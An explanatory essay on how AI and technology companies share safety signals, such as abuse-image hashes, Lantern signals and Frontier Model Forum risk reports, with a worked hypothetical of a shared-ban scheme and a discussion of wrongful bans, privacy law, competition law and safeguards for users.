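| Libraries of known abuse images | Hashes of the images | Companies with access to the library | Compares uploads, then removes and reports matches |
| OpenAI's tools of November 2026 | Detection software and guidance | Organisations that adopt them | Strengthens its own detection |

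The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and later joined by Amazon and Meta. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about risks to public safety and national security. For example, if Anthropic found a way around its safeguards against biological weapons that might also work on Gemini, it could warn Google without naming any user, and Google could then test Gemini and fix the flaw.

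Companies use Lantern to share signals, such as web addresses, that may help identify individual offenders. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies against online child abuse, launched it in November 2023 because offenders often meet children on one service and move them to another. In an early trial, the file-storage company Mega shared web addresses linked to abuse, and Meta used them to find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. The Coalition treats a signal as a clue rather than proof, and each company must decide for itself whether the user broke its rules.

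AI companies already use shared libraries of abuse images. OpenAI compares uploads with hashes from its own child-safety team and from Thorn, a child-protection charity. Hashes can only identify catalogued images, so OpenAI also uses a Thorn classifier to look for new material. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its own detection tool, advice for developers and support for police investigators. Under OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, developers remain responsible for their users.

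Other companies are sharing tools too. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes a two-day event at OpenAI's headquarters where 56 people from 16 member companies worked on safety technology already in wide use. At Google, Brooks (2026) announced a system that identifies and tags AI-generated abuse material. Such tags could save investigators from searching for a child who does not exist, but they would have to be very reliable, because wrongly tagging a photograph of a real child could delay a rescue.

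### One banned user in a shared-signal scheme

Suppose a company that runs an image generator bans a man for repeatedly trying to make child sexual abuse material. The company, a gaming platform and a chatbot provider all belong to a hypothetical scheme modelled on Lantern.

1. A reviewer at the image generator confirms the violation. The company closes the account and makes the report that American law requires.
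2. The company sends the scheme the man's email address, his username, the type of violation and the date. It does not send his conversations.
3. The gaming platform finds the same email address among its users. Its staff check his activity there and find that he has been asking children to move to a private messaging app. They close his account and file their own report, with evidence that the image generator never had.
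4. The chatbot provider also finds a match, but he has used its product only to ask about car repairs. It leaves the account open and reviews it again after three months.
5. Both companies tell the scheme what they found, so that the image generator can judge whether its signals are useful.

The scheme has helped protect children on the gaming platform, even though the company behind the image generator could not see what the man did there. But if he registers elsewhere with a new email address, the signal will no longer match. And if he downloads an open-weight model, no member will see what he does with it.

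Now suppose a thief took over a woman's account on the image generator and used it for the same purpose, and the company mistakenly sent her details to the scheme. Staff at the gaming platform find nothing wrong with her account there, so she keeps it. If the platform automatically closed every matching account, she would lose hers because of what the thief did on another service.

Independent review can prevent many wrongful bans. Suppose the scheme circulates signals about 10,000 people, of whom 500 are innocent, each with accounts at four other members. Automatic bans would wrongly close 500 × 4 = 2,000 more accounts. If each company reviewed its own evidence and wrongly confirmed 2% of these cases, 40 accounts would close. But a reviewer who knows that another company has banned someone for child abuse may read an innocent message with suspicion. If that raised the error rate to 20%,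 400 accounts would close. A second reviewer who does not know about the signal should therefore decide whether the user's conduct justifies a ban.

### Privacy, competition and mistaken bans

A user who accepts one company's terms may not expect that company to tell a competitor that they are a suspected child abuser, and the accusation could ruin their life if it leaked. Where the Stored Communications Act applies, it lets an American provider give another company a user's account records but generally not the contents of their messages. European data protection law is stricter. Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation limits private companies' use of data about criminal offences, so a scheme that labels people as offenders may need specific authority in national law.

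Supporters can answer that sharing an email address is less intrusive than having every company monitor all its users more closely. This argument is convincing for child abuse, where the harm is severe and companies largely agree on what to prohibit. It would be much weaker for election content, since OpenAI forbids campaigning that Anthropic allows. A shared list of people banned for political material would apply the strictest company's rules to other companies' customers.

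Competition law also limits how companies can cooperate. If OpenAI and Google agreed not to serve someone, a court could treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. The risk is lower if they exchange facts and each decides alone. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

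Sharing information is harder to defend when it protects the companies' own business. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about Chinese competitors that trained models on their outputs. Uncertainty over competition law reportedly limited what they shared. The companies have both safety and commercial reasons for this exchange, as OpenAI does for banning such training. A scheme that handles such cases should keep them separate from reports about weapons or child abuse.

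British banks have long dealt with similar objections. They and other lenders record suspected fraudsters in a database run by Cifas, a non-profit organisation. Members are not supposed to refuse a customer solely because of an entry, and people can ask to see their records and challenge them. Even so, some people discover an entry only when a bank turns them away. A scheme for AI companies could adopt the same protections and add several more:

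- Limit signals to serious conduct that members define in the same way and that a person has confirmed.
- Share only the details needed to find a match, and delete them after a fixed period.
- Require each company to base any penalty on evidence from its own service, except where there is an immediate danger to life.
- Tell users when a signal contributed to a penalty, unless this would endanger a victim or an investigation.
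- Give users one place to see and dispute the information about them.
- Have an outside auditor publish the number of signals, penalties and reversals.

A correction needs to reach every company that received the original signal. When the woman with the hacked account wins her appeal, the company running the image generator should withdraw its signal within a day, and those companies should have to delete it and reconsider any penalty based on it. Otherwise she would have to find out which services had acted on the signal and appeal to each one separately.
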